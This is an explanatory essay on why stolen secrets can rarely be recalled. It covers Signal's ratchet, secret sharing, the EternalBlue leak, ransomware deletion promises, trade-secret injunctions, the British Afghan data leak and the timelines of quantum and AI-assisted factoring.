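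A system has forward secrecy if a thief who steals its current keys cannot use them to read earlier messages. It has post-compromise security if later messages can become safe again after the theft. The term "post-compromise security" comes from Cohn-Gordon, Cremers and Garratt's *On Post-compromise Security* (2016), which first defined the idea formally.

Garratt's talk on the messaging app Signal, *A Formal Security Analysis of the Signal Messaging Protocol*, explains how forward secrecy and post-compromise security make an attack harder. If a system has neither property, a spy can record encrypted traffic for years, then steal one long-term key and read all of it. With forward secrecy, the spy has to steal the key first, wait for an interesting conversation and then actively intercept it. With post-compromise security as well, the spy has to start intercepting immediately after the theft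 and never stop.

Alice and Bob can regain security after a thief steals all of Bob's secrets, which is called post-compromise security, if they keep a shared secret that changes with every exchange. After one exchange that the thief does not interfere with, the shared secret has a new value that the thief doesn't have. Garratt (2018), in *Realistic, Strong and Provable Key Exchange Security*, accepts that this recovery is impossible for systems that start afresh each time, because the thief can do any calculation that Bob can and Alice cannot tell them apart.

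Signal does this with a procedure called a ratchet, after the tool that turns in only one direction. *The Double Ratchet Algorithm* (Perrin, Marlinspike and Schmidt, 2025) gives the full specification, but a five-message conversation is enough to show how it works.

Alice's phone holds a chain key. For each message, it puts the chain key through a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse. The function produces a new chain key and a message key, which encrypts only that message. The phone then deletes the message key and the old chain key. Bob's phone does the same calculation when the message arrives, so both phones derive the same keys.

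Suppose Alice sends messages 1 and 2, and then a border officer takes her phone for ten minutes and copies every key on it. The officer can run the key derivation function forwards from the current chain key to read message 3, but can't feasibly run it backwards to read messages 1 and 2. This protection of past messages is called forward secrecy.

To shut the officer out again, the phones need new randomness. They get it from Diffie–Hellman, shown here with tiny numbers. Each phone picks a private number, raises 5 to that power, divides by 23 and sends the remainder. Alice's private number is 6, so she has sent 8. Bob's is 15, so he sends 19 along with message 4. Alice's phone raises 19 to the power 6, and Bob's raises 8 to the power 15. Both divide by 23 and get the remainder 2, which neither phone ever sent. They mix the 2 into the chain key for message 4. The officer copied Alice's 6 and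 can see Bob's 19, so the officer can also calculate the 2 and read message 4.

Alice's phone now picks a new private number, 9, and sends 11 with message 5. Raising 19 to the power 9 gives Alice 10, and raising 11 to the power 15 gives Bob 10. The officer has seen 19 and 11 go by but needs either 9 or 15 to get any further. (With numbers this small the officer could try them all. Real private numbers have more than 70 digits.)

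| Message | Sender | Can the officer read it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Alice | No | Alice's phone had already deleted the keys |
| 3 | Alice | Yes | It depends on the stolen chain key |
| 4 | Bob | Yes | It depends on Alice's stolen private number |
| 5 | Alice | No | It depends on a private number chosen after the theft |

The theft exposed two messages before the channel recovered. *How fast do you heal?*, by Blazy, Boureanu and colleagues, compares secure channels by the number of messages that stay exposed before recovery.

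The healing works only against someone who just listens. An officer who intercepts the traffic can swap in new numbers and stay in the conversation, and one who tampers with the phone's random-number generator can predict Alice's next choice. Perrin and colleagues advise anyone who suspects a compromise to replace the keys or the device immediately, which is ordinary revocation. Forward secrecy also protects only the keys, so if Alice's phone stores her old messages as readable text, the officer copies those too.

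Their specification, revised in November 2025, also considers a thief who copies a phone's keys today, records the encrypted messages that follow and waits for a quantum computer that can work out private numbers from public ones. Diffie–Hellman healing gives no protection against that thief, so the revised design adds another ratchet, built on mathematics that cryptographers expect to resist quantum computers.

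### Splitting a secret and refreshing the pieces

Some secrets have to stay the same for years. *Proactive secret sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) describes a way to protect them. It builds on secret sharing, an older method that splits a secret among several computers so that a thief has to break into more than one of them to steal it.

To split the secret 7 among three servers, a scheme can use a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and give the servers the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two servers can combine their points to find the line and recover the 7. One server cannot, because lines through its point can cross the axis at any height. Real schemes do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that a single share reveals nothing about the secret.

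A thief could still rob one server this year and another the next. So at regular intervals the servers jointly pick a random line through zero, say y = 4x, and each adds the line's value at its own x to its share. The shares become 14, 21 and 28, which lie on y = 7 + 7x. The secret is still 7, and no server had to reassemble it. The servers then erase the old shares. A thief who took the 10 from the first server last week and takes the 21 from the second this week gets a line that meets the y-axis at −1 instead of 7.

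The thief now has to steal shares from two servers between one refresh and the next. Herzberg and colleagues give the example of a secret that has to last five years: refreshing the shares weekly cuts the time available to the thief from five years to one week. If each of the three servers has a 1 per cent chance of a break-in in any week, independently of the others, the thief's chance of getting enough shares to recover the secret within five years is about 98 per cent without refreshing and about 7 per cent with weekly refreshing.

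That result depends heavily on the assumption that break-ins at the servers are independent. If one administrator's password opens all three servers, as one administrator's credentials gave access to so much of Maersk's network, splitting the secret adds very little protection. A thief who gets two shares in the same week has the secret permanently.

Refreshing shares works especially well for keys, because the servers can use their shares to produce a signature together without assembling the key on one machine. A document is harder to protect this way, since somebody eventually has to read it. Herzberg and colleagues list medical records, wills and the formula for Coca-Cola among the things their owners cannot replace. Sharing makes these harder to steal, but it doesn't help after a theft.

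### From passwords to genomes

How much of a loss the owner can cancel depends on how many systems accept the stolen item and whether a substitute exists. The table lists items from the easiest to replace to those that are impossible to replace.

| Stolen item | Who can replace it | What the old copy is still good for |
|---|---|---|
| Password | The user, in a minute | Other sites where the user chose the same one |
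| Signing or encryption key | The organisation that runs the system | Messages the thief has already recorded |
| SIM card or login token | The issuer, one object per person | Little, once the new one is in use |
| National identity number | The government, usually case by case | Matching the person to older records |
| Fingerprints | Nobody | Recognising the person for life |
| Genome | Nobody | Recognising the person and their relatives, and learning about their health |

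National identity numbers can be replaced, but the process is slow and never quite complete, because a new number has to stay linked to the old one or the holder would lose their pension record and credit history. The numbers distinguish people who share a name, but many businesses also treat knowing the number as proof of identity. If they stopped doing so, a stolen number would be of little use to a thief and nobody would need a new one. That would take agreement among thousands of organisations, whereas Microsoft could act alone.

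Replacement also solves part of the problem of stolen fingerprints. An employer whose staff open doors with a fingertip can switch to cards, so the stolen prints no longer work. But a print also identifies its owner. If an American official whose prints were in the OPM files crosses a border under another name, whoever has those files can match the prints at the desk. The victim doesn't run any of the systems used for that match, so has nothing to switch off. Genomes are worse because relatives share much of them, so a theft from one person also exposes brothers, sisters and children who never used the laboratory. Model weights are as hard to revoke as a genome because they run on any suitable computer the thief has.

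### Stolen attack tools

An attack tool that exploits a software flaw works only on machines that still have the flaw. Once a machine is patched, every copy of the tool stops working against it, whoever has the copy. Patching therefore works like revoking a stolen password or key, except that the software's maker has to write the patch and its users have to install it. The agency that lost the tool can only warn them.

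EternalBlue, the tool that helped NotPetya spread, is the best-known example. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had used it to break into computers through a flaw in Windows file sharing. From 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published stolen NSA tools. According to press reports, the NSA told Microsoft about the flaw after learning that EternalBlue might have been stolen. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. Ullrich (2017), in *ETERNALBLUE*, noted that Microsoft credited nobody with reporting the flaw, which is consistent with a private warning from the NSA.

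The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April, 31 days after the patch, so in theory the theft was already harmless to anyone who kept supported machines up to date. Some of the other tools relied on flaws that Microsoft had patched years earlier, including one in 2010 and another in 2014, according to the list of fixes reproduced in Security Affairs' *Microsoft says it has fixed exploits leaked by Shadow Brokers in March*.

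Many owners had not installed the patch. Before the WannaCry ransomware attack, criminals had already used the leak to infect more than 400,000 computers in about 150 countries with one of the NSA's tools, according to Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017). On 12 May, 59 days after the patch, WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread from machine to machine. It had more than 230,000 victims, according to Virus Bulletin (2018). NotPetya followed on 27 June, 105 days after the patch, and infected machines that still lacked it. It could also spread using stolen credentials, so it infected Maersk's patched computers too.

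Like a new password, a patch does not undo an earlier break-in. It closes the flaw but leaves in place any malware that an intruder has already installed through it, so an owner who patched in late April still had to check for earlier intrusions.

The patch that followed the NSA's warning protected Windows users from the Shadow Brokers, but it also protected the NSA's own targets from the NSA. RSA and SK Telecom could give their customers new secrets that worked as well as the old ones, whereas the NSA could replace EternalBlue only by finding another flaw. An agency that merely suspects a theft therefore has a reason to keep quiet and hope it is wrong, and as long as it does, all the software's users are exposed to whoever has the copy.

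## Attempts to have stolen copies deleted or suppressed

An owner who cannot make a stolen copy useless can still try to have it deleted or suppressed. Companies have paid thieves to delete files, and owners of secrets have asked courts to bar people from using or publishing them.

### Paying thieves to delete files

For several years, LockBit was one of the busiest ransomware gangs. It ran the software and the leak website, while freelance hackers called affiliates broke into victims' networks for a share of the ransom. A victim who paid usually got a key to unlock its encrypted machines and a promise that the gang would delete the files it had copied.

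In February 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA), the FBI and other police forces took over LockBit's servers and found files belonging to victims who had paid. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, quoted the NCA's conclusion that a payment "does not guarantee that data will be deleted". That May the NCA's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* stated that LockBit did not routinely delete stolen data after a payment. According to *Did LockBit really delete your data if you paid them* (2024), even the affiliates did not know this, so an affiliate could have promised deletion in good faith and been wrong.

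Many lawyers and consultants had recommended paying because LockBit had a strong financial incentive to keep its word, according to *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) by Coveware, a company that handles extortion cases for victims. The advice was partly right, because a victim can see whether its files have appeared online, and a gang that publishes after a payment will find the next victim harder to persuade. But nobody outside the gang can see whether it has kept a copy, so keeping one did LockBit no harm until the police opened its servers.

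Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims for much of the American health system, was attacked the same month by BlackCat, a gang with a similar division of labour. On 3 March an affiliate complained on a criminal forum that Change had paid $22 million for a decryption key and to prevent the publication of four terabytes of stolen data, and that BlackCat had kept all the money. Krebs on Security (2024) reported that BlackCat's affiliates normally earned 60 to 90 per cent of a ransom, which would have been $13 million to $20 million in this case. The affiliate still had the data. A month later another gang, RansomHub, threatened to publish it unless it was paid, and SecurityWeek concluded that the affiliate had changed gangs. Andrew Witty, then chief executive of Change's parent company, told Congress that the decision to pay had been his own.

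PowerSchool, whose software holds the records of more than 60 million students, paid the thieves after a data theft in December 2024. Dissent (2025), in *PowerSchool paid a hacker’s extortion demand*, reported that the company told its clients it had observed the deletion of the data. One district then told families that no copies existed and that they did not need to do anything, according to a letter quoted by WPR, Wisconsin's public radio network. In May 2025, districts from North Carolina to Toronto began receiving ransom demands based on the same data. A PowerSchool spokesperson said that the extortionists had contacted only four districts, according to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site. The company said it had known that the thieves might not delete the data but had thought paying was the best way to keep it from becoming public.

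PowerSchool's payment failed to get the stolen data deleted. Families who believed the data was gone had no reason to watch for fraud, so for several months they were worse off than if nobody had reassured them.

A victim can check a decryption key in a minute by trying it on a locked file, but can't check that every copy of the stolen data has been deleted, since there may be copies that even the person promising deletion doesn't know about. A video of someone deleting a folder proves only that one copy has gone. The gang's operators may have another, as at LockBit, or the affiliate may, as at Change Healthcare. Someone else may also have stolen the data from the gang. In June 2026 the software company Klue told its customers that a gang called Icarus had said it was taking steps to delete their sales records, reportedly after a payment. Another group, which seems to have broken into Icarus,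 then posted what looked like the same customers' data and demanded its own ransom.

Some victims now know this and negotiate anyway. Martin (2026), in *Leaked chats show Russian extortion gang sending ‘agents’ into US law firms*, describes messages between the Silent Ransom Group and a law firm whose files an intruder had copied onto a flash drive in its New York office. The firm had authorised $1 million but, citing LockBit, wanted proof that the gang would destroy every digital and physical copy, which no gang could supply. In early October 2026 an unidentified person published thousands of the group's messages. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) notes that the messages named several victims who had paid to keep their incidents private. The gang may well have kept its word to these victims, but the leak of its messages still exposed them.

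### Fewer victims pay

A payment can still be rational if it makes publication less likely or delays it. Suppose a firm expects publication to cost it $5 million, and puts the chance of publication at 50 per cent if it refuses and 20 per cent if it pays. Paying is then worth up to 0.3 × $5 million, or $1.5 million. If the firm allows for the risk that cheated affiliates or people who steal from the gang will publish the data, and raises the second figure to 40 per cent, paying is worth at most $500,000. Nobody has good data for either percentage. Whatever the thief promises, the firm usually still has to pay the cost of notifying customers and regulators.

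Most victims now refuse to pay. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026), which draws on Coveware's cases from the second quarter of 2026, reports that 19 per cent of all victims paid, the lowest rate on Coveware's record, and that 15 per cent paid when attackers had only stolen data. Because the 19 per cent includes these theft-only cases, the rate for other victims was higher. Attackers had encrypted data or disrupted systems in 42 per cent of cases, and if all the others were pure theft, about 25 per cent of the disrupted victims paid. Both published rates rose slightly in the third quarter, when nearly 80 per cent of incidents still ended without a payment.

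Coveware sells incident response and its owner, Veeam, sells backup software, so both gain when companies prepare to refuse payment. Veeam cautions that the figures come from Coveware's casework, not a representative sample. Companies that hire a specialist may be better able to refuse. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey by another security vendor, found that 48 per cent of victims with encrypted data had paid. The true payment rate is therefore uncertain, but a higher rate after encryption makes sense because a working key can end an outage.

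The decline is clearest for CL0P, a gang that steals data from many companies at once through flaws in file-transfer software. Coveware's *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25 per cent of the more than 100 victims of its 2021 campaign paid. Many of them could not tell what the gang had taken and saw payment as a way to make the problem go away. Veeam puts the rate at close to 20 per cent for a campaign in early 2023, about 2.5 per cent for the MOVEit campaign months later, and zero for one in 2024. But MOVEit had more than 2,000 victims, so 2.5 per cent means about 50 payments, probably twice as many as the 2021 campaign produced. A gang that can copy from thousands of companies at once can tolerate a very low payment rate, up to a point.

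### Court orders against using or spreading a secret

American judges call a harm irreparable when a later award of money could not compensate for it. A company facing such harm can ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that binds the other side before the trial. In *FMC Corp. v. Taiwan Tainan Giant Industrial Co.* (1984), the federal appeals court in New York explained why the loss of a trade secret qualifies: "A trade secret once lost is, of course, lost forever." The law protects a trade secret only while it stays secret. Once the public has it, the owner can no longer enforce any right against later users, and no jury could work out what all of them would have owed.

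Owners began to cite the FMC decision to argue that any misuse of a trade secret caused irreparable harm. The same court rejected that argument in *Faiveley Transport Malmo AB v. Wabtec Corp.* (2009). Wabtec had made Faiveley's train air brakes under licence, and after the licence ended it brought out its own version, using what Faiveley said were its manufacturing secrets. The trial judge granted an injunction, but the appeals court set it aside, reasoning that a court may presume irreparable harm when a thief is likely to spread a secret or otherwise destroy its value. A thief who only wants to profit from the secret often has as much reason as the owner to keep it quiet, and money can usually make up for the owner's lost sales.

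The owner doesn't regain exclusivity in either situation. A court could have made Wabtec pay or barred it from using what it knew, usually for no longer than Wabtec would have needed to work it out alone, but Wabtec's engineers would still have known it. The reasoning in *Faiveley* also depends on an identifiable defendant who can pay. RansomHub's members were anonymous criminals who didn't care what an American judge ruled, and a foreign intelligence service is beyond a court's reach even when it has been identified.

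Timing also limits these orders, because an injunction against disclosure loses almost all its value once the secret becomes public.

### The British list of Afghan applicants

After the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, thousands of Afghans who said they had worked with British forces applied to move to Britain. In February 2022 someone at the Ministry of Defence sent a spreadsheet outside the government. According to UK Defence Journal's *Afghan allies failed by years of delay and secrecy, say MPs*, it appeared to cover about 150 applicants but held 33,000 lines of data on about 18,800 applicants and their relatives. Although the ministry released the data by mistake, it was left in the same position as a victim of theft.

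The ministry learned of the leak 18 months later, on 14 August 2023, when an anonymous Facebook user posted the details of ten people on the list. It feared that the Taliban would obtain the rest and use it to find and kill people who had asked for British help. It could not search every device that might hold the file, but it could try to stop the Taliban from learning that the file existed.

The Ministry of Defence applied to the High Court for an injunction. On 1 September 2023 Mr Justice Robin Knowles went further than it had requested and granted a super-injunction, which prohibited people from revealing either the leak or the order itself. The order applied to the whole world, though in practice only to people who obey English courts. In *Ministry of Defence v Global Media and Entertainment Limited*, Chamberlain (2025), the judge who took over the case, recorded that the media never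 mentioned the leak while the order was in force, although several news organisations knew of it. Word still spread in other ways, and by 2025 a law firm had 667 clients, 154 of them in Afghanistan, who knew that some kind of breach had occurred.

Secrecy made the Taliban less likely to look for the file, which gave the government time to move people out. But the people it did not plan to move could not hide from a danger they had not been told about. In May 2024 Chamberlain decided to lift the order because he thought it was probably doing this larger group more harm than good, and the Taliban were likely to get the list within months or years anyway. The Court of Appeal overruled him that summer because it thought lifting the order would turn a real possibility that the Taliban would get the list into a "virtual certainty".

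The government could not recall the list, so in April 2024 it opened a secret resettlement scheme, the Afghanistan Response Route, for people whom the leak had put at risk. The scheme worked a little like revoking a stolen password, because an entry on the list is much less useful to an attacker in Afghanistan once the person it describes lives in Britain, but it cost far more. The National Audit Office's *MoD does not know exact cost to date of Afghan data breach* gives the ministry's estimate as about £850 million for 7,355 people, or about £116,000 each, before legal costs and compensation. The auditors said that the ministry had not given them enough evidence to have confidence in the total.

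The scheme had brought 3,383 people to Britain by June 2025, according to EIN's *Public Accounts Committee criticises MoD for “farrago of errors”*. By May 2025, 16,156 people on the list or related to someone on it had arrived in total, most of them by other routes that were open to them regardless of the leak. Ministers had once planned a much larger scheme. In 2024 they agreed to offer places to another 2,300 people, or 11,500 with their immediate families, which Chamberlain assumed would cost several billion pounds.

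In January 2025 the government asked Paul Rimmer, a retired civil servant who had worked in intelligence, to reassess the danger. Rimmer (2025) concluded in *The Independent Policy Review* that the list was "unlikely to substantially change an individual's existing exposure". The Taliban already had the old government's payroll, pension, medical and bank records. They also had a military and police pay system with about half a million records, each with at least 40 fields, linked to fingerprints and other biometric data. In close-knit communities, neighbours usually knew who had worked for whom. Rimmer found no clear evidence that the Taliban had the list, but thought it would be a "piece of a puzzle" and not a decisive one if they got it.

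How much harm a copy does depends on what other information its new holder already has. Other stolen databases probably made the OPM clearance files more dangerous, while in Afghanistan, by Rimmer's account, the other records made the list less dangerous because they already contained most of what it could reveal.

Rimmer's conclusions removed the legal case for secrecy. The government closed the scheme to newcomers, and the super-injunction ended at noon on 15 July 2025. Chamberlain replaced it with a narrower interim order that forbade anyone to publish the personal data and required anyone with a copy to surrender or destroy it on request, with an exemption for accredited journalists and lawyers. This was the closest the law came to recalling the list, but making a request required knowing who had a copy.

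### Whether the government overreacted

Critics of the response can point to Rimmer's evidence and his view that an "extremely significant intervention" had addressed a possibly limited extra risk. He also suspected that the government had made the list look more valuable than it was by creating a special scheme and obtaining an unprecedented court order to protect it. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Shifting heaven and earth?* (2026) blames part of the cost on decisions ministers made in secret under the injunction about how many people to move, how fast and into what housing. Parliament and the auditors could not question those decisions because they did not know about them.

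A rough calculation supports the critics. The British government values preventing one death at about £2 million when it makes road-safety decisions. At that rate, the scheme would justify its £850 million if it prevented about 425 deaths, nearly 6 per cent of the people it was meant to move. Rawadari, an Afghan human-rights group, documented 91 killings of former officials and their relatives in 2024, from all causes. The real number is surely higher, because the Taliban make such killings hard to document. Even so, to justify the spending, the list alone would have had to cause several years' worth of the known deaths among a small fraction of the people at risk.

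The comparison leaves out torture and imprisonment, and it treats the Afghans as strangers. They had asked Britain for protection, often because they had fought beside its soldiers, and Britain had exposed them. When the leak became public, the opposition spokesman, whose party had been in office in 2023, told Parliament that the priority had been to prevent an official's mistake from leading to torture or murder. The fear had a basis, since Human Rights Watch found in late 2021 that the Taliban had used employment records to identify former members of the security forces for arrest and execution. Unlike old employment records, the leaked list showed who had sought Britain's help and, in many cases, how to contact them.

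Rimmer did not rule out added danger. He relied largely on interviews and evidence that he called anecdotal, and wrote that no one could ever be certain the breach had been contained. A government witness later told MPs that Rimmer's review had established "a different risk appetite", which suggests that some of the change was in how much danger ministers would accept rather than in the facts. According to AfghanEvac, an American group that campaigns for Afghan allies, the Defence Committee declined to treat his findings as final. The caseworker who first alerted the government to the leak told The Independent that thousands of people were still in danger in Afghanistan.

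The decision to hide the leak in September 2023 is easier to defend than relying on the same assessment for another 16 months. At first, officials did not know who had the file, and a few weeks of silence did little harm compared with the deaths it might prevent. But journalists had reported in August 2021, six months before anyone sent the spreadsheet, that the Taliban had inherited the biometric and payroll databases. An outside reviewer could have raised this in autumn 2023, before the government committed to moving thousands of people. Chamberlain left it to others to consider whether courts were right to give so much weight to such assessments. He noted that the ministry intended to publish a version of a statement about which of Rimmer's material the original assessors had been able to see.

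## How long a stolen secret keeps its value

Rimmer thought the Afghan list would add little because the Taliban already knew most of what was on it. Many secrets lose their value in a similar way over time, as a rival makes the same discovery, a plan goes ahead in public view, or a product goes on sale and competitors take it apart. The thief still has the copy but no longer gains much from it, so an irreversible theft may do harm for only a limited time.

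### Shelf life and head start

A secret's shelf life is how long it would stay valuable if nobody stole it. A thief's head start is how long the thief would have needed to get the same knowledge without stealing it. The harm lasts for the shorter of the two.

Suppose a paint maker earns an extra $10 million a year because no rival can match its drying agent, and expects a better chemical to replace it in eight years. A competitor with a good laboratory would have worked out the recipe in two years, so stealing it gains the competitor two years and costs the paint maker at most $20 million. Thieves who would save the most time by stealing a secret are often the least able to use it. A competitor with no chemists would never have worked out the recipe, so it gains all eight years and the possible loss rises to $80 million, but it may not be able to make the drying agent even from the recipe.

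American judges have used the head start to decide how long an injunction should last. The leading case is *Winston Research Corporation v. Minnesota Mining and Manufacturing Company* (1965), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Mincom, a division of the company now called 3M, had developed a tape recorder that ran at an unusually steady speed. It had removed the flywheel and made the rotating parts lighter so that the machine could correct itself faster. Before the recorder went on sale, the head of the project left to found Winston Research and hired some of Mincom's technicians. Mincom had taken four years to develop its machine, according to LexPlug's case summary, *Winston Research Corp. v. Minnesota Min. & Mfg. Co*, while Winston took just over one, according to Carroll's *Winston Research Corp. v. 3M Corp*.

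The trial judge barred Winston from selling its machine for two years. 3M wanted a permanent ban and Winston wanted none, but the appeals court kept the two years. An honest competitor could have started only when Mincom's recorder reached the market and revealed its secrets, and would then have needed about two years to build a successful machine. The ban took away the time Winston's founders had gained by breaking their promises, and left them free to use their skills afterwards.

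Different secrets in one product can have different head starts. In a dispute between two ski makers that reached the same court in 1974, the trial judge barred Head from using K-2's secret base assembly for two years and its secret surface layer for one, according to Syfert's digest of later cases. The federal appeals court in New York was less generous to owners, taking the view that once a patent had published a secret, a judge could not stop even the person who had misused it from using it. That person therefore kept whatever time the theft had saved.

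### Secrets that leak sooner and secrets that last a lifetime

Peter Swire, a law professor who served on the panel that reviewed American surveillance after Edward Snowden's leaks, argues that intelligence secrets that might once have lasted 25 years or more are now exposed well before then, according to New America's summary of *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* (2015). Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog, lists his reasons: computers and the internet make it easy to copy and spread information, many technology workers have libertarian views, and the work of intercepting communications has changed. Snowden's case combined all of these. He was a systems contractor who objected to the surveillance and could carry away an archive that would once have filled a lorry.

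Swire took the term half-life from physics, where it means the time in which half of a radioactive sample decays. A secret with a half-life of 25 years has a 50 per cent chance of surviving 25 years and a 25 per cent chance of surviving 50 years. With a half-life of ten years, those chances fall to about 18 per cent and 3 per cent.

A secret's half-life describes how soon someone is likely to expose it, and its shelf life describes how long it would have mattered if it had stayed secret. Exposure does the most harm to secrets with a short half-life and a long shelf life.

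Swire's causes are plausible, but nobody can measure the half-life of government secrets directly, because any count leaves out the secrets that agencies have kept. Stolen secrets also don't always become public, as the OPM files show. Swire advises agencies to plan for when a programme will leak instead of asking whether it will, and that advice holds up even if the trend is weaker than he thinks. He adds in Just Security that agencies cut off from outsiders are bad at predicting how those outsiders will react.

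Some secrets stay sensitive for longer than any agency could safely expect to keep them. Obama's 2009 order on classified information generally ended secrecy after 25 years, but it allowed the identities of human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction to stay secret for more than 50. A spy who helped the United States at 25 may still be alive 55 years later, and so may the spy's children. American privacy law protects a patient's medical file until 50 years after death. A genome stays sensitive even longer because it partly describes grandchildren not yet born.

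### Encrypted files that a thief keeps for later

Encryption protects a stolen file only until someone breaks the encryption, so the owner of a long-lived secret has to worry about copies that nobody can read yet. In the 1940s the US Army collected copies of thousands of encrypted telegrams between Moscow and Soviet missions in the United States. The Soviet cipher was unbreakable if its users never reused a page of key, but the printers had duplicated some pages. In December 1946 the codebreaker Meredith Gardner read a message from 1944 that listed scientists on the American atomic bomb project. Work on the telegrams, later named Venona, continued until 1980. Fixing the cipher would not have protected the telegrams the Army had already collected.

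Much of today's encryption depends on arithmetic that is easy to do but hard to reverse. In RSA, the method that gave the SecurID company its name, the owner of a key chooses two prime numbers and publishes their product and a second number. With the tiny primes 3 and 11, the owner could publish 33 and 3. To send the message 4, someone raises 4 to the power 3, divides the result, 64, by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. To recover the message, the owner needs a private number. The owner subtracts 1 from each prime and multiplies the results to get 2 × 10 = 20. The private number is 7, because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. Raising 31 to the power 7 and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message.

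An eavesdropper who saved the 31 can read it by factoring 33 into 3 and 11, even years later. Real RSA keys are usually 2,048 binary digits (bits) long, or 617 decimal digits. The sender normally uses RSA to encrypt a short key that unlocks a long file, so factoring one number can open everything the sender locked that way. Deleting old keys, as Signal does, doesn't prevent later decryption, because an eavesdropper who had the right mathematical method could recalculate the keys from the public numbers in a Diffie–Hellman exchange.

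A large enough quantum computer would make both calculations easy. Michele Mosca, a Canadian mathematician, argued in 2015 that systems meant to keep information secret for a long time should therefore change their encryption earlier than others. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, wrote that the change would be "neither easy nor fast". His rule for when to worry is

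x + y > z

where x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years needed to change the systems, and z the years until someone can break the encryption. The two terms on the left add up because the owner keeps sending files under the old encryption until the last day of the change, and that last file must then stay secret for x more years.

The table gives the longest time a file would be readable while still sensitive, for an organisation that needs five years to change over to post-quantum cryptography. *Getting Started With Quantum Security & PQC*, a PostQuantum.com guide, says that a large enterprise might easily take several years to do so, and that a quantum break could plausibly arrive within 10 to 15 years.

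| Data | x | x + y | Exposure if z = 15 | Exposure if z = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freight contract | 1 year | 6 | None | None |
| Product design | 12 years | 17 | 2 years | 9 years |
| Medical file | 30 years | 35 | 20 years | 27 years |

Changing the encryption faster protects the medical files only a little. If a hospital changed everything tomorrow, a file it sent today would still be sensitive for 30 years and readable after 15. Mosca's sum also leaves out files already sent. A file sent ten years ago has 20 sensitive years left, so anyone who recorded it could read it for the last five.

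The number z is a guess. According to Utimaco's *What is the Mosca-theorem?*, Mosca estimated in April 2015 that a quantum computer had a 1 in 7 chance of breaking some important public-key encryption by 2026, and a 1 in 2 chance by 2031. No quantum computer has publicly broken a key that anyone uses, which fits his estimate for 2026.

### Advances in factoring during 2026

Ordinary computers have also been shortening z. In *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, McPherrin (2026) describes searching archived web browsers for old keys and factoring a 512-bit one on a desktop computer. The Netscape browser trusted that key in March 1999 to vouch for websites.

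On 19 September 2026 Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored a much longer number, RSA-896, with the company's AI model Claude. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gives its two 135-digit primes. RSA had published the number as part of a challenge, so it protected nobody's data. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs), and the calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which works out at some 1,100 GPUs. This was the second record in 16 days, but Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, stresses that 2,048-bit keys remain out of reach of ordinary computers.

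McPherrin, writing twelve days before Weis's result, thought that a government or another organisation with many computers could factor a 1,024-bit key. As a rough estimate, the standard formula for the running time of the best public method makes a 1,024-bit number about 30 times harder to factor than RSA-896. That would take about 900 GPU-years, or a month on 10,000 GPUs. (The formula ignores memory, which would make the task harder.) According to the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026), the same formula makes a 2,048-bit number about 35 billion times harder than RSA-896. In November, AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found ways to factor 1,024-bit keys and to forge signatures made with them that both need fewer computing resources than earlier methods (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*).

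Websites stopped using 1,024-bit keys more than a decade ago, so few live connections are at risk. But an intelligence service that recorded a foreign ministry's traffic in 2008 may still have the recordings. Factoring each key would take 900 GPU-years, so the service would choose its targets carefully, although one factored key could decrypt years of messages if the ministry had used it for that long.

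In December, *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that three US agencies had disclosed that AI companies had found weaknesses in encryption now in use. The agencies said the weaknesses did not present an "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, saying that each company had found weaknesses in the mathematics while testing unreleased models. Neither would describe its methods. They said the findings did not affect NIST's new post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. The two companies had planned to finish moving their own systems to those standards several years from now, but have brought the date forward to the first half of 2027. NIST (2026) also told other organisations to make the move much faster.

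The new methods may eventually be broken too. In November Anthropic found a quantum attack on some of the mathematics behind NIST's standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of independent cryptographers, concludes that against the current standards, the attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks that are already impractical. The group recommends continuing to adopt the new methods and building systems whose encryption the owner can replace quickly.

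All this reduces y for organisations that act, but it does not change x and makes z harder to estimate. Almost everyone now has to choose a value for z without knowing which systems are weak, because the companies and the government have withheld the details. An organisation whose data will still be sensitive in the 2050s should probably assume that anything it sent before changing over will one day be readable. It can still replace any passwords in those messages and warn the people named in them.

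### What Soviet spies saved in time

A thief who can read a secret may still be unable to do much with it. The theft of the atomic bomb's design is the best-studied case, because historians can compare what the spies delivered with what the Soviet Union built.

In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the American atomic bomb project, gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, including its dimensions. On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of it. The CIA had thought 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence, so by his estimate the theft saved them two or three years. In 1951 a congressional committee had estimated that the spies advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months.

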